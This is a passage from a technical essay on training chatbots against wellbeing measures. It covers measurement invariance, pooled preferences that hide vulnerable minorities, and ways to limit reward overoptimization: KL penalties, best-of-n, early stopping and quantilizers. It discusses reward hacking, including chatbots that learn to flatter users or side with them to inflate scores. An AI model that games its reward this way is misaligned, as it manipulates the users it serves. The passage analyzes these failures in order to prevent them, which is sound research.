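Better questions or larger surveys wouldn't help, because the measurement is already correct. If the developer's goal is the highest total wellbeing, this isn't a Goodhart effect, since A delivers it. But many people would object to one user losing 10 points so that nineteen others can gain 1 point each. A developer who trains on the mean accepts that exchange, perhaps without noticing.

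A chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would score higher than either version. It could treat the 95% as A does and the 5% as B does, for a mean of 0.97.

### When the same number means different things

Using a chatbot less may be a sign of recovery for many people, but for a housebound woman who gets most of her company from the chatbot, it may mean she has lost support. Suppose each one-hour drop in weekly use goes with a 1-point gain in wellbeing for nine users in ten and a 3-point loss for the tenth. The average is a 0.6-point gain, so rewarding lower use looks sound. Breaking the results down by group would reveal the harm done by version A but not this harm, because the housebound users' lower use would count as an improvement in their own group's figures too.

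Psychologists check questionnaires for this problem by testing measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. The usual test assumes that a person's answer to item $i$ is

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \eta + e_i$$

where $\eta$ is the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure and $e_i$ is error. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the amount by which the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the answer expected from someone with an average level of the trait. Researchers fit this model to both groups, force more and more of its numbers to be equal, and check whether it still fits.

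Configural invariance requires only that the same items measure the same trait in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of survey data, a one-unit rise in the trait then means the same thing in each group, so researchers can compare how strongly the trait is related to other variables. To compare the groups' averages, they need scalar invariance, which also requires equal intercepts.

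Unequal loadings would distort training directly. If an item has a loading of 1 for most users and 0.5 for a minority, a chatbot that improves everyone's wellbeing by 2 points raises the majority's answers by 2 and the minority's by 1. The chatbot then gets twice as much reward for helping someone in the majority as for helping someone in the minority by the same amount.

Kaplan-Kahn, Benecke and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement invariance of the PROMIS emotional distress and subjective well-being domains*, tested seven scales for invariance, using answers from up to 140 autistic teenagers and about 400 from the general population. The depression and positive mood scales had scalar invariance. The anger and stress scales had only metric invariance, and the scales for anxiety, life satisfaction, and meaning and purpose had neither. Autistic teenagers scored about 3 points lower on life satisfaction,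 but without scalar invariance that gap may not reflect a real difference.

This is awkward for a developer because life satisfaction and meaning are closer to long-term wellbeing than mood is. The autistic sample was small, so a scale that passed might fail in a larger one. A scale that passes might also stop working during training. If a chatbot flatters one group more than another, it can raise that group's answers without changing the trait the scale measures, and the two groups' intercepts will no longer match.

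A questionnaire can also be fairly accurate overall and still contain misleading items. For *Evaluating measures to assess loneliness in autistic adults*, Grace, Remington and colleagues (2023) gave 203 autistic adults two standard loneliness questionnaires and asked them directly how often they felt lonely. The scores correlated moderately with the direct answers, at about 0.5. But participants objected that some items, such as one on how often they felt outgoing and friendly, counted a liking for solitude as loneliness. A chatbot rewarded when users' answers to that item improve might push a contented person to socialize more than she wants.

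### Lonely users and companion chatbots

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Heavier users generally reported higher wellbeing. But the 12% who named companionship as their main purpose scored about half a point lower than others with the same level of use, on a wellbeing scale that averages answers to six questions.

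That gap was wider among people more willing to disclose to chatbots. Companionship users scored 0.28 points lower than others at an average willingness to disclose, and 0.66 points lower at one standard deviation above average. This result is fragile, because disclosure no longer made a statistically significant difference when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead.

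People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and more willing to confide in them. But the link between this companionship and low wellbeing was about as strong for them as for people with many close relationships.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that close relationships went with a smaller wellbeing advantage among heavy users. The same equation implies that heavy use in general went with a larger wellbeing advantage among people with few close relationships. Each standard deviation of extra use goes with 0.36 points more wellbeing for someone one standard deviation below average in close relationships, compared with 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* links intense use among people with small networks to poor wellbeing. People with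 small networks did report lower wellbeing than people with large networks, but the heavier users among them tended to report higher wellbeing than the lighter users.

These findings are all correlations from a single survey. Using a chatbot for companionship may make people unhappy, unhappy people may turn to chatbots for companionship, or something else, such as illness, may cause both. If the unhappiness comes first, a developer who penalised companionable conversations would turn lonely people away without making them less lonely.

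Other studies leave it unclear whether chatbots help or harm lonely people. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest people. PsyPost's *turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes an exploratory longitudinal study, which suggests that loneliness leads to chatbot use and that this use may deepen the loneliness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds mixed results, and notes that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use.

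### Users with mental disorders, autism or a recent loss

Interviews can show how a plausible score would be wrong about a particular person, though not how common that person's experience is. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had diagnosed conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. Sixteen used one at least once a day. One young man would look dependent in a usage log because he talked to ChatGPT daily while his father had cancer, but he did so because he didn't want to add to his father's burden.

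Participants generally trusted chatbots to help with mild or moderate distress but not with crises or trauma, so the same person might need a long conversation one evening and a referral the next. All of them had chosen to use chatbots for support, and the study excluded people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and similar conditions. It therefore provides little evidence about some of the people who may be most at risk.

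*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes autistic users who rely on ChatGPT to start tasks, calm down and interpret ambiguous messages. One asked for help while overwhelmed at a public swimming pool. Many valued the chatbot because it seemed neutral, so training it toward the warmth that an average rater likes could make it worse for them.

Grief is a problem for any score based on mood, because the score can't distinguish pain that is part of mourning from pain that the chatbot is prolonging. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a Character.AI user who recreated a dead dog and found the conversation comforting, but it also made them miss her. A chatbot trained only on mood ratings might steer such users to a happier subject. That isn't always wrong. Another user warned that a chatbot's version of a dead girlfriend could eclipse the real memories.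 In *Remember You* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate the dead, users drew comfort from the chatbots but worried about dependence, and one mourner compared hers to a crutch.

### How pooled ratings hide a minority

Another problem with training reward models on choices between two replies is that a choice doesn't record how much the difference mattered. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing.

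In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose the information costs 80% of students 0.1 points each in wasted time and is worth 5 points to the other 20%. Including it gives an average benefit of

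$$0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.92$$

yet 80% of the choices favour leaving it out. If the information were worth only 0.2 points to the low-income students, everybody would choose exactly as before, but including it would lower the average by 0.04. Identical data can therefore come from a population that needs the information and from one that is better off without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem is general, and that even unlimited anonymous choices can't always reveal which reply has the highest average benefit.

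They also prove what the standard method finds instead. It ranks replies by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of possible replies and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose reply $a$ over reply $b$. The reply that wins most often on average gets the highest reward.

A bland reply can win even when it helps users least on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* with an example about long and short summaries, and the same numbers work for advice. In the advice version, a third of users gain 4 points from being challenged, 1 from a mild mixture and 0 from being listened to. Another third gain 4 from being listened to, 1 from the mixture and 0 from being challenged. The rest gain 1 from the mixture and nothing from the others. The mixture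 has the lowest average, 1 point compared with 1.33 for each alternative. But if people always choose what is best for them, it wins two thirds of its comparisons and gets the highest reward.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit this can cost. They call the imaginary person whom a reward model represents a "mythical user". Let $\beta$ describe how reliably people choose the reply that is better for them, with benefits between 0 and 1. If each person makes one choice, then in the worst case even the best possible training method falls short of the ideal by a factor of at least

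$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta = 5$, that is about 2.5, so users could get as little as 39% of the achievable benefit. Standard reward-model training can do much worse, especially with a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model.

These are theorems about worst cases and don't show that any released chatbot has failed a minority this way. The Borda count can also be helpful because it gives less weight to extreme preferences, and a few users may strongly want something harmful. A developer can avoid the identification problem by collecting numerical wellbeing answers, because a model fitted to those numbers recovers the average. But a point has to mean the same thing for everybody, and even then the average may favour version A.

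### Protecting the worst-off group

The most direct remedy is to maximize the average of whichever group $g$ does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[W \mid g]$$

Version A scores −10 on this objective and version B scores 0.4, so training would select B. The objective seems too strict, because training would still select B if A gave the majority 5 points and the minority 0.3.

A worst-group objective, which aims to help the group that is worst off, requires comparing wellbeing levels between groups, and people's choices between replies don't reveal those levels. Adding 5 points to everything a group experiences changes none of its choices, but it may change which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues therefore rule out worst-group objectives for choice data. Survey answers do provide levels, but comparing them between groups requires scalar invariance, meaning that people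 with the same wellbeing give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. The life-satisfaction scale in Kaplan-Kahn and colleagues' study lacked this property.

A developer can compare each group's outcome with the best outcome a single policy could give that group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a training method that makes this comparison for many groups at once, even if they overlap. They tested it on human ratings of four coffees. On average across runs, the worst-served group got about 93% of the enjoyment possible under the best fixed rule for that group, compared with 78% under a method that ignored groups.

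Coffee is very different from bereavement. The method also requires developers to name the groups in advance, and the chatbot must know which ones a user belongs to, both in training and in use. Precision depends on how many members of a group take part, so a group that makes up 1% of users needs a total sample 50 times as large as one that makes up half for the same precision.

### Optimizing the lower tail

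Developers who don't know which groups to name can look at the people with the worst outcomes, whoever they are. One objective is the average wellbeing of the bottom fraction $\alpha$ of users:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[W \mid W \le q_{\alpha}(\pi)\right]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the level that a fraction $\alpha$ of users fall at or below. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a simpler version that maximizes $q_\alpha$ itself. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number, and training can then favour replies whose low scores aren't too low.

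| Objective | Version A | Version B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all users | 0.45 | 0.4 | A |
| Mean of the worst-off group | −10 | 0.4 | B |
| Mean of the bottom 10% | −4.5 | 0.4 | B |
| Level at the 10% mark | 1 | 0.4 | A |

In the last row, the simpler version misses the harm to A's users because only 5% of them are harmed, and the user at the 10% mark has gained a point. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% mark, which would detect this case but could miss harm to one user in a thousand.

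Some people get worse whatever a chatbot does, as in Luettgau and colleagues' advice trial. In real wellbeing data, the bottom 10% would therefore mostly be people who had lost a job or fallen ill. A developer can compare the bottom 10% under two randomly assigned versions of a chatbot, but can't see how a particular person would have fared with the other version. To help the people whom the chatbot itself harms, the developer still has to find out what those people have in common.

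### Letting users set the goal

Users could instead decide what counts as success for them. If $s_j$ is the score on aim $j$, the reward for user $u$ would be

$$r_u = \sum_j w_{u,j}\, s_j$$

with weights $w_{u,j}$ that the user chooses and that add up to one. Suppose long evening chats score 0.9 for company and 0.2 for independence from the chatbot, while brief replies score 0.3 and 0.8. With a default weight of 0.7 on independence, brief replies earn 0.65 and long chats earn 0.41. If the housebound woman puts a weight of 0.8 on company, long chats earn 0.76 and brief replies 0.40.

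Using personal weights avoids having to decide how much solitude is healthy for somebody else. But a gambler might ask for encouragement to gamble, and a depressed user might aim too low. The chatbot could also talk people into easy goals, as with usage limits. Personal weights don't remove the need for measurement invariance, because the scores still have to be accurate for each user.

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) cites research in which neurodivergent users found chatbots' default replies too neurotypical, so they wrote their preferences and neurotype into the instructions. The replies then suited them better, but the users had disclosed information that could be used against them.

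### Information that helps and exposes

A chatbot that detects that a user is isolated can learn to give her more time or to flatter her, depending on what its training rewards. If the wellbeing score is easy to inflate, a worst-group objective could make matters worse, because it focuses training on the group with the lowest scores, and flattering those users may be the quickest way to raise their scores.

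Developers can reduce the exposure by asking for preferences instead of diagnoses. A user who writes "Use short, literal sentences and don't praise me" gives the chatbot most of the information it needs without using the word "autistic". Developers can also keep group labels away from the chatbot and use them only to check results, but the chatbot then has to treat everyone alike. In the opening example, that means accepting version B's mean of 0.4 instead of 0.97.

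Withholding labels that mark vulnerable users protects them only partly, because Williams and colleagues' chatbots could identify susceptible users from the conversation alone. A developer who collects no information about vulnerable users may therefore have no way to check how a chatbot treats them, even if the chatbot can identify them.

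## Limiting how hard the score is optimized

A developer who can't make a wellbeing score accurate for everyone can still optimize it less. Mild optimization might capture most of the real benefit before the chatbot begins to exploit the score's errors. Developers can limit optimization by adding a KL penalty, choosing the highest-scoring of only a few responses, stopping training early, or using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring responses instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

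### The rise and fall of the true reward

The case for limiting optimization rests largely on experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published in 2022. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could measure the "true" reward at every stage. They then optimized against a smaller reward model, the proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the policy moved away from the starting model, the true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

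With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The training curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. Since KL divergence is the square of $d$, the entire gain is lost when the divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for training. The training formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't describe the start of training.

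The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a follow-up from 2024, found that the training formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods have the same problem.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer can't tell from the theorem which of these patterns a particular score will produce.

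*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of data. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 1,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is about 3.0, so a budget above 3 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural) can't raise the ceiling. A million comparisons would support 9.9 nats, but the ceiling on the gain would rise by only 80%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable reward followed this pattern closely, though once again a large reward model supplied the truth.

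A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily allow harder optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing models with judges that either reasoned before deciding or answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but the writing models trained with the other judges reached the better peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writing model's rating from a separate reference model climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a writing model trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had reached 542. The judges' own training also differed, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

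### KL penalties

A KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ points from the wellbeing score $S$ for each nat of divergence from the starting model. In the earlier example of the user who quarrelled with her sister, replies that blame the sister rose from 10% to 45% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. Those two policies are 0.41 and 1.58 nats from the starting model. Setting $\beta = 1$ would limit such replies to 23%, but it would slow a drift toward good advice just as much. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, in general, a KL penalty limits the damage a proxy can do but does not correct the proxy.

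The same paper notes that some developers now train large models without the penalty. Its clearest example is training on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards. No rule can check whether a user's life has improved, so success without the penalty on reasoning tasks is a poor reason to drop it when training on wellbeing.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty added little benefit beyond what early stopping would give. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

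A penalty also becomes weaker if the developer keeps moving its anchor. Suppose a company trains each release from the previous one and penalizes divergence only from that release. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that $k$ such rounds have the same effect in theory as one round with $\beta/k$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of replies that blame the sister would rise from 10% to 45% after the first release, 86% after the second, and 98% after the third. In the paper's experiments, resetting the anchor gave a higher true reward than lowering $\beta$, so the theory may be too pessimistic about quality. The theoretical result is still a good reason to measure each release against the original model.

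### Best-of-n

Best-of-n needs no training, and the developer can calculate its divergence in advance. Rank every possible response by score, so that $u$ runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If there are no ties, the best of $n$ random draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

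For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.835 nats. Even n = 1,000 gives only 5.9.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, so the true divergence can be lower. If the only possible replies to the quarrel are blaming the sister and asking about her side, best-of-16 blames the sister unless all 16 draws ask about her side. It therefore blames her 81% of the time, and the divergence is 1.42 nats.

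The density $nu^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so best-of-16 can't make any response more than 16 times as likely. A harmful reply that starts at 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 16 in 10,000. A trained policy has no such limit, and at the same KL divergence of 1.835 nats it could give that reply 26% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize. A developer who finds that best-of-16 is safe has therefore learned little about a trained policy at the same KL divergence.

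Soft best-of-n weakens the selection further. It draws $n$ responses and picks response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score. Setting $\lambda$ to zero makes the choice random, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues built a test in which the score was correct except among the top 5% of responses, where it ranked worse responses higher. From about n = 50, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave 10% more true reward than picking the highest-scoring response.

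*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the method on robot control models with n = 75 and found smaller gains. The better settings raised safe task completion by 8 to 9 points over a robot without selection, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of error.

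Another option is to keep optimizing the score hard but penalize unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the predictor fails on a new response, the method subtracts a penalty from that response's score. In the paper's tests, results kept improving as n grew, while with ordinary best-of-n they improved and then got worse. The method should penalize a bizarre reply that the reward model scores too highly, but flattery is so common in ordinary conversation that it would probably escape the penalty.

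### Early stopping

The simplest way to stop early is to save the chatbot at intervals and keep the version with the best true results. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, that would have been the version from step 200, when the separate HealthBench score peaked. Karwowski and colleagues offer a stopping rule for developers who can't see the true results but have some idea of how wrong the proxy could be.

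They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Any reward is then a direction in the space of these lists, and the proxy and the true reward are two directions with some angle between them. The developer supplies $\theta$, the largest angle thought possible, and stops at the first step $i$ where

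$$\frac{J_S(\pi_{i+1}) - J_S(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M S\rVert$$

The left side is the score gained per unit of change in behaviour, where $J_S$ is a policy's expected total score. On the right, $\lVert MS\rVert$ is the steepest gain possible in any direction, where $M$ removes the part of the reward that no policy can affect.

The rule follows from geometry. Suppose the next step points at an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy, so that it gains $\cos\varphi$ times the maximum possible. The true reward could lie up to $\theta$ from the proxy on the other side, which would put it $\varphi + \theta$ from the step. If that angle exceeds 90 degrees, the step might lower the true reward. The angle can exceed 90 degrees exactly when $\cos\varphi$ is below $\sin\theta$. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, training must stop once a step gains less than half the maximum.

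The guarantee depends mainly on $\theta$. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues also assume that the gain per unit of change shrinks as training continues, but if this assumption is wrong, training only stops at a worse point than necessary. The rule is also hard to apply in practice because it requires the occupancy measure. That is manageable for a small grid, but a chatbot's "situations" are all the conversations it could have, so a developer could at best estimate the measure from samples.

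In the toy problems, the rule prevented every decline in true reward. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimization as soon as any reward within the angle might fall.

For wellbeing, the stopping rule would probably end training almost immediately. If random changes in behaviour move the score and wellbeing with a correlation of 0.5, the angle between them is 60 degrees, and training must stop when a step raises the score by less than 87% of the maximum. A correlation of 0.9 would lower that threshold to 44%. Nobody has measured this correlation for a deployed chatbot.

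### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in a paper presented in 2016. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), the aim was an agent that uses its goal to find good actions without being drawn to strange ones. A quantilizer ranks the starting model's responses by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. It is the same as the starting model when $q = 1$ and becomes a maximizer as $q$ approaches zero.

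Quantilization's main attraction is that it bounds harm even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. The responses in the top fraction have total probability $q$ under the starting model, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by $q$ to make the total one. A response on the boundary gets a smaller share, and the rest get zero. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a lemma that $Q(y) \le p(y)/q$ for every response.

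Now let $h(y)$ be any harm that is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_y Q(y)\,h(y) \ \le\ \sum_y \frac{p(y)}{q}\,h(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[h]$$

so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the starting model's. If the starting model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and q = 0.01, the quantilizer gives one at most 100 times as often, or 1% of the time. It reaches that figure only if every harmful reply scores in the top 1%. A maximizer would give a harmful reply every time if that reply had the highest score.

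A 1% rate may still be far too high. A chatbot that sends ten million replies a day could go from 1,000 harmful replies to 100,000. The bound is also useless for any behaviour already more common than $q$. Cheng and colleagues found that leading models sided with 51% of the forum writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ could raise that to 100% without violating the bound.

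The bound also does not protect good behaviour. If the starting model usually asks a sensible question before giving advice, and the score undervalues such questions, the quantilizer can stop asking them altogether. In Carey's analysis, the guarantee holds only as long as there is a limit to how much the score undervalues a response.

Conversations cause a further problem because a chatbot makes many choices in a row. Suppose that one reassuring reply is harmless but two in a row are harmful, and that the starting model reassures 1% of the time, independently each turn. The chance that it reassures on two given turns in a row is 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that works reply by reply could reassure on both turns in every conversation. The original bound still holds if the harms of separate replies simply add up, but dependence on a chatbot probably builds up over many replies.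 Quantilizing whole conversations would restore the bound, but the developer can't draw a hundred complete conversations with a live user and pick one.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the score omitted part of the designer's aim. In all three, the quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the score, but they did clearly better than imitation of human players in only one game (at q = 0.01) and somewhat worse in the other two. Quantilizers therefore seem more useful for protecting against a bad score than for getting much out of a good one.

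### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty works only if the policy has to move far from the starting model to exploit the score's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this condition fails when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Their construction finds the responses whose error exceeds some huge threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. Those responses add at least $c$ to the average score, because each is worth more than $t$. The divergence is roughly

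$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

where $P(X>t)$ is their original probability. With heavy tails, this goes to zero as $t$ grows. The table gives the divergence for a gain of at least about 10 points ($c = 10$) under a heavy tail and a lighter one.

| Threshold | Share of replies changed | KL if $P(X>t) = t^{-3}$ | KL if $P(X>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

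With the heavy tail, the developer would see a much higher average score and almost no divergence. But 99,999 of every 100,000 replies would be the same as before, and the other would be an abnormal reply whose score is far too high, so users would be no better off. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" means that all benefit is lost, not that users are badly harmed. They also note that although such policies exist, training may not find them.

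If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true benefit, weakening the penalty instead makes the true benefit grow without limit, provided the benefit has no upper limit. The errors must meet both conditions. Suppose a score is exact for very good and very bad replies but noisy for middling ones, and the noise is twice as spread out as true quality. The highest scores then go to middling replies with lucky errors, and extreme optimization brings no benefit even though the tails are light. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error and benefit are unrelated, and constructs a heavy-tailed case in which optimizing the score drives the expected benefit to zero.

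Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores of ordinary text looked roughly normal, and a search for text with extreme scores found none high enough to justify the divergence needed to produce it. They suspect that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depended on the true reward rather than from heavy tails.

Survey answers have a maximum, so a small share of replies can't raise the average much. On a scale from 0 to 10, changing 1% of replies can raise the average answer by at most 0.1. RLVER's emotion score and rubric scores also have a maximum. A reward model's output doesn't necessarily have one, so a model that has learned to predict answers on a 10-point scale could give a strange reply a 40 unless the developer caps the output, which is easy to do.

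Capping has a drawback too, because it can hide extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were capped. Losses in wellbeing can also be huge, but on a survey that stops at 0, a miserable month scores much the same as a ruined life, and someone who has died doesn't answer. A bounded survey therefore rules out catastrophic Goodhart but can badly understate the worst harm. It also doesn't prevent ordinary score inflation, such as flattery that moves everybody from 6 to 7.

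### Where to stop when nobody can see the curve

Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they used a model's score as the true reward. For wellbeing, each point on the curve would require a trial with real users. In the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, individual scores varied by about 0.4 and the best setting made a difference of 0.05. A developer would need to follow roughly 1,000 users per version for several weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, so testing ten versions would take about 10,000 users. Differences near the peak are even smaller, and detecting one of 0.01 would take 25 times as many people.

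However, the developer doesn't need to find the exact peak. On the best-of-n curve, overshooting it by 20% loses 4% of the maximum gain, and overshooting by 50% loses a quarter. So a trial of a few widely spaced optimization strengths could be worth running, even if it located the peak only roughly. The peak would still be an average across users, some of whom may do worse from the first step.

Khalaf and colleagues' analysis suggests a more direct test. If a policy weights replies by $e^{\lambda S}$, raising $\lambda$ changes average wellbeing at a rate equal to the covariance between score and wellbeing among the policy's current replies. The developer should stop raising $\lambda$ when higher-scoring replies to the same message no longer lead to higher wellbeing. The covariance would be very hard to measure, though, because one reply has a tiny effect on a month of somebody's life. Williams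 and colleagues' chatbots also learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, which leaves little time to notice the harm.

All four methods also treat the starting model as safe, but it may already be sycophantic. If the model in the quarrel example began by blaming the sister 40% of the time instead of 10%, training with the same penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the rate to 83% instead of 45%, with almost the same divergence from the starting model. The penalty would also limit training that made the model more candid. A developer should probably correct known faults in the starting model before using it as the reference.

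A small divergence can also affect many people. Raising the share of replies that blame the sister from 10% to 11% produces a divergence of 0.0005 nats. An auditor who knew exactly what to look for would need about 5,500 replies about the quarrel before the evidence favoured a change by 20 to 1. But over ten million conversations about quarrels, 100,000 more people would hear that the other person was at fault. The errors don't cancel out, because every user talks to the same model.

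Rare behaviour can grow even faster under a small limit on average divergence. With a limit of 0.02 nats per reply, a policy could raise the frequency of a harmful reply from 1 in 10,000 to 63 in 10,000. Capping how much more likely any single reply may become, as a quantilizer does, protects better against rare harms than capping the average divergence.

### Which failures mild optimization reduces

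Mild optimization helps more against extremal failures than against the other three Goodhart variants, because all four of its methods keep the chatbot closer to familiar conversations. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop in their curves mainly to extremal failures, so stopping before the drop avoids most of the loss they measured.

Limiting optimization helps less with regressional error. If errors are normally distributed, selecting less hard means the score overstates the real benefit by less, but it also gives up some of that benefit. If errors are heavy-tailed, the share of each extra score point that reflects real benefit shrinks toward zero, so there is much more reason to limit optimization.

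Causal failures remain however weakly the score is optimized. For example, telling a joke just before the survey is close to what the starting model would do anyway. Weak optimization produces fewer such jokes, but they still raise the score without improving wellbeing.

A quantilizer limits how often a model manipulates its users, provided the starting model almost never does so and the harm doesn't build up over many replies. A KL penalty gives weaker protection, since a small, well-aimed change in behaviour can do a lot of damage while keeping the penalty low. Neither method limits how much a company can improve its published score by choosing whom to survey.

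## Combining several wellbeing measures

Mild optimization doesn't change the errors in a score. Developers can also try to reduce those errors by training on several measures at once, such as a survey, a judge model's rating and a usage log. This helps more when their errors differ.

### When another measure helps

Suppose each of $k$ scores equals the true benefit plus an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by $k^2$. There are $k$ variances of $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, so it comes to

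$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier example of 100 policies, the benefit had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 9. Averaging four measures cuts the error variance to 2.25 if their errors are independent, but only to 6.3 if the errors have a correlation of $r = 0.6$. At that correlation, adding more measures cannot bring it below $rs^2 = 5.4$, where $s^2$ is the error variance of a single measure. Averaging just two measures with independent errors brings it to 4.5, which is lower than even a hundred of the correlated measures can reach.

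A developer who used one score to pick the best of the 100 policies got a benefit of about 0.8. Combining four scores would raise the benefit to 1.4 if their errors were independent, or to 0.9 if their errors were correlated.

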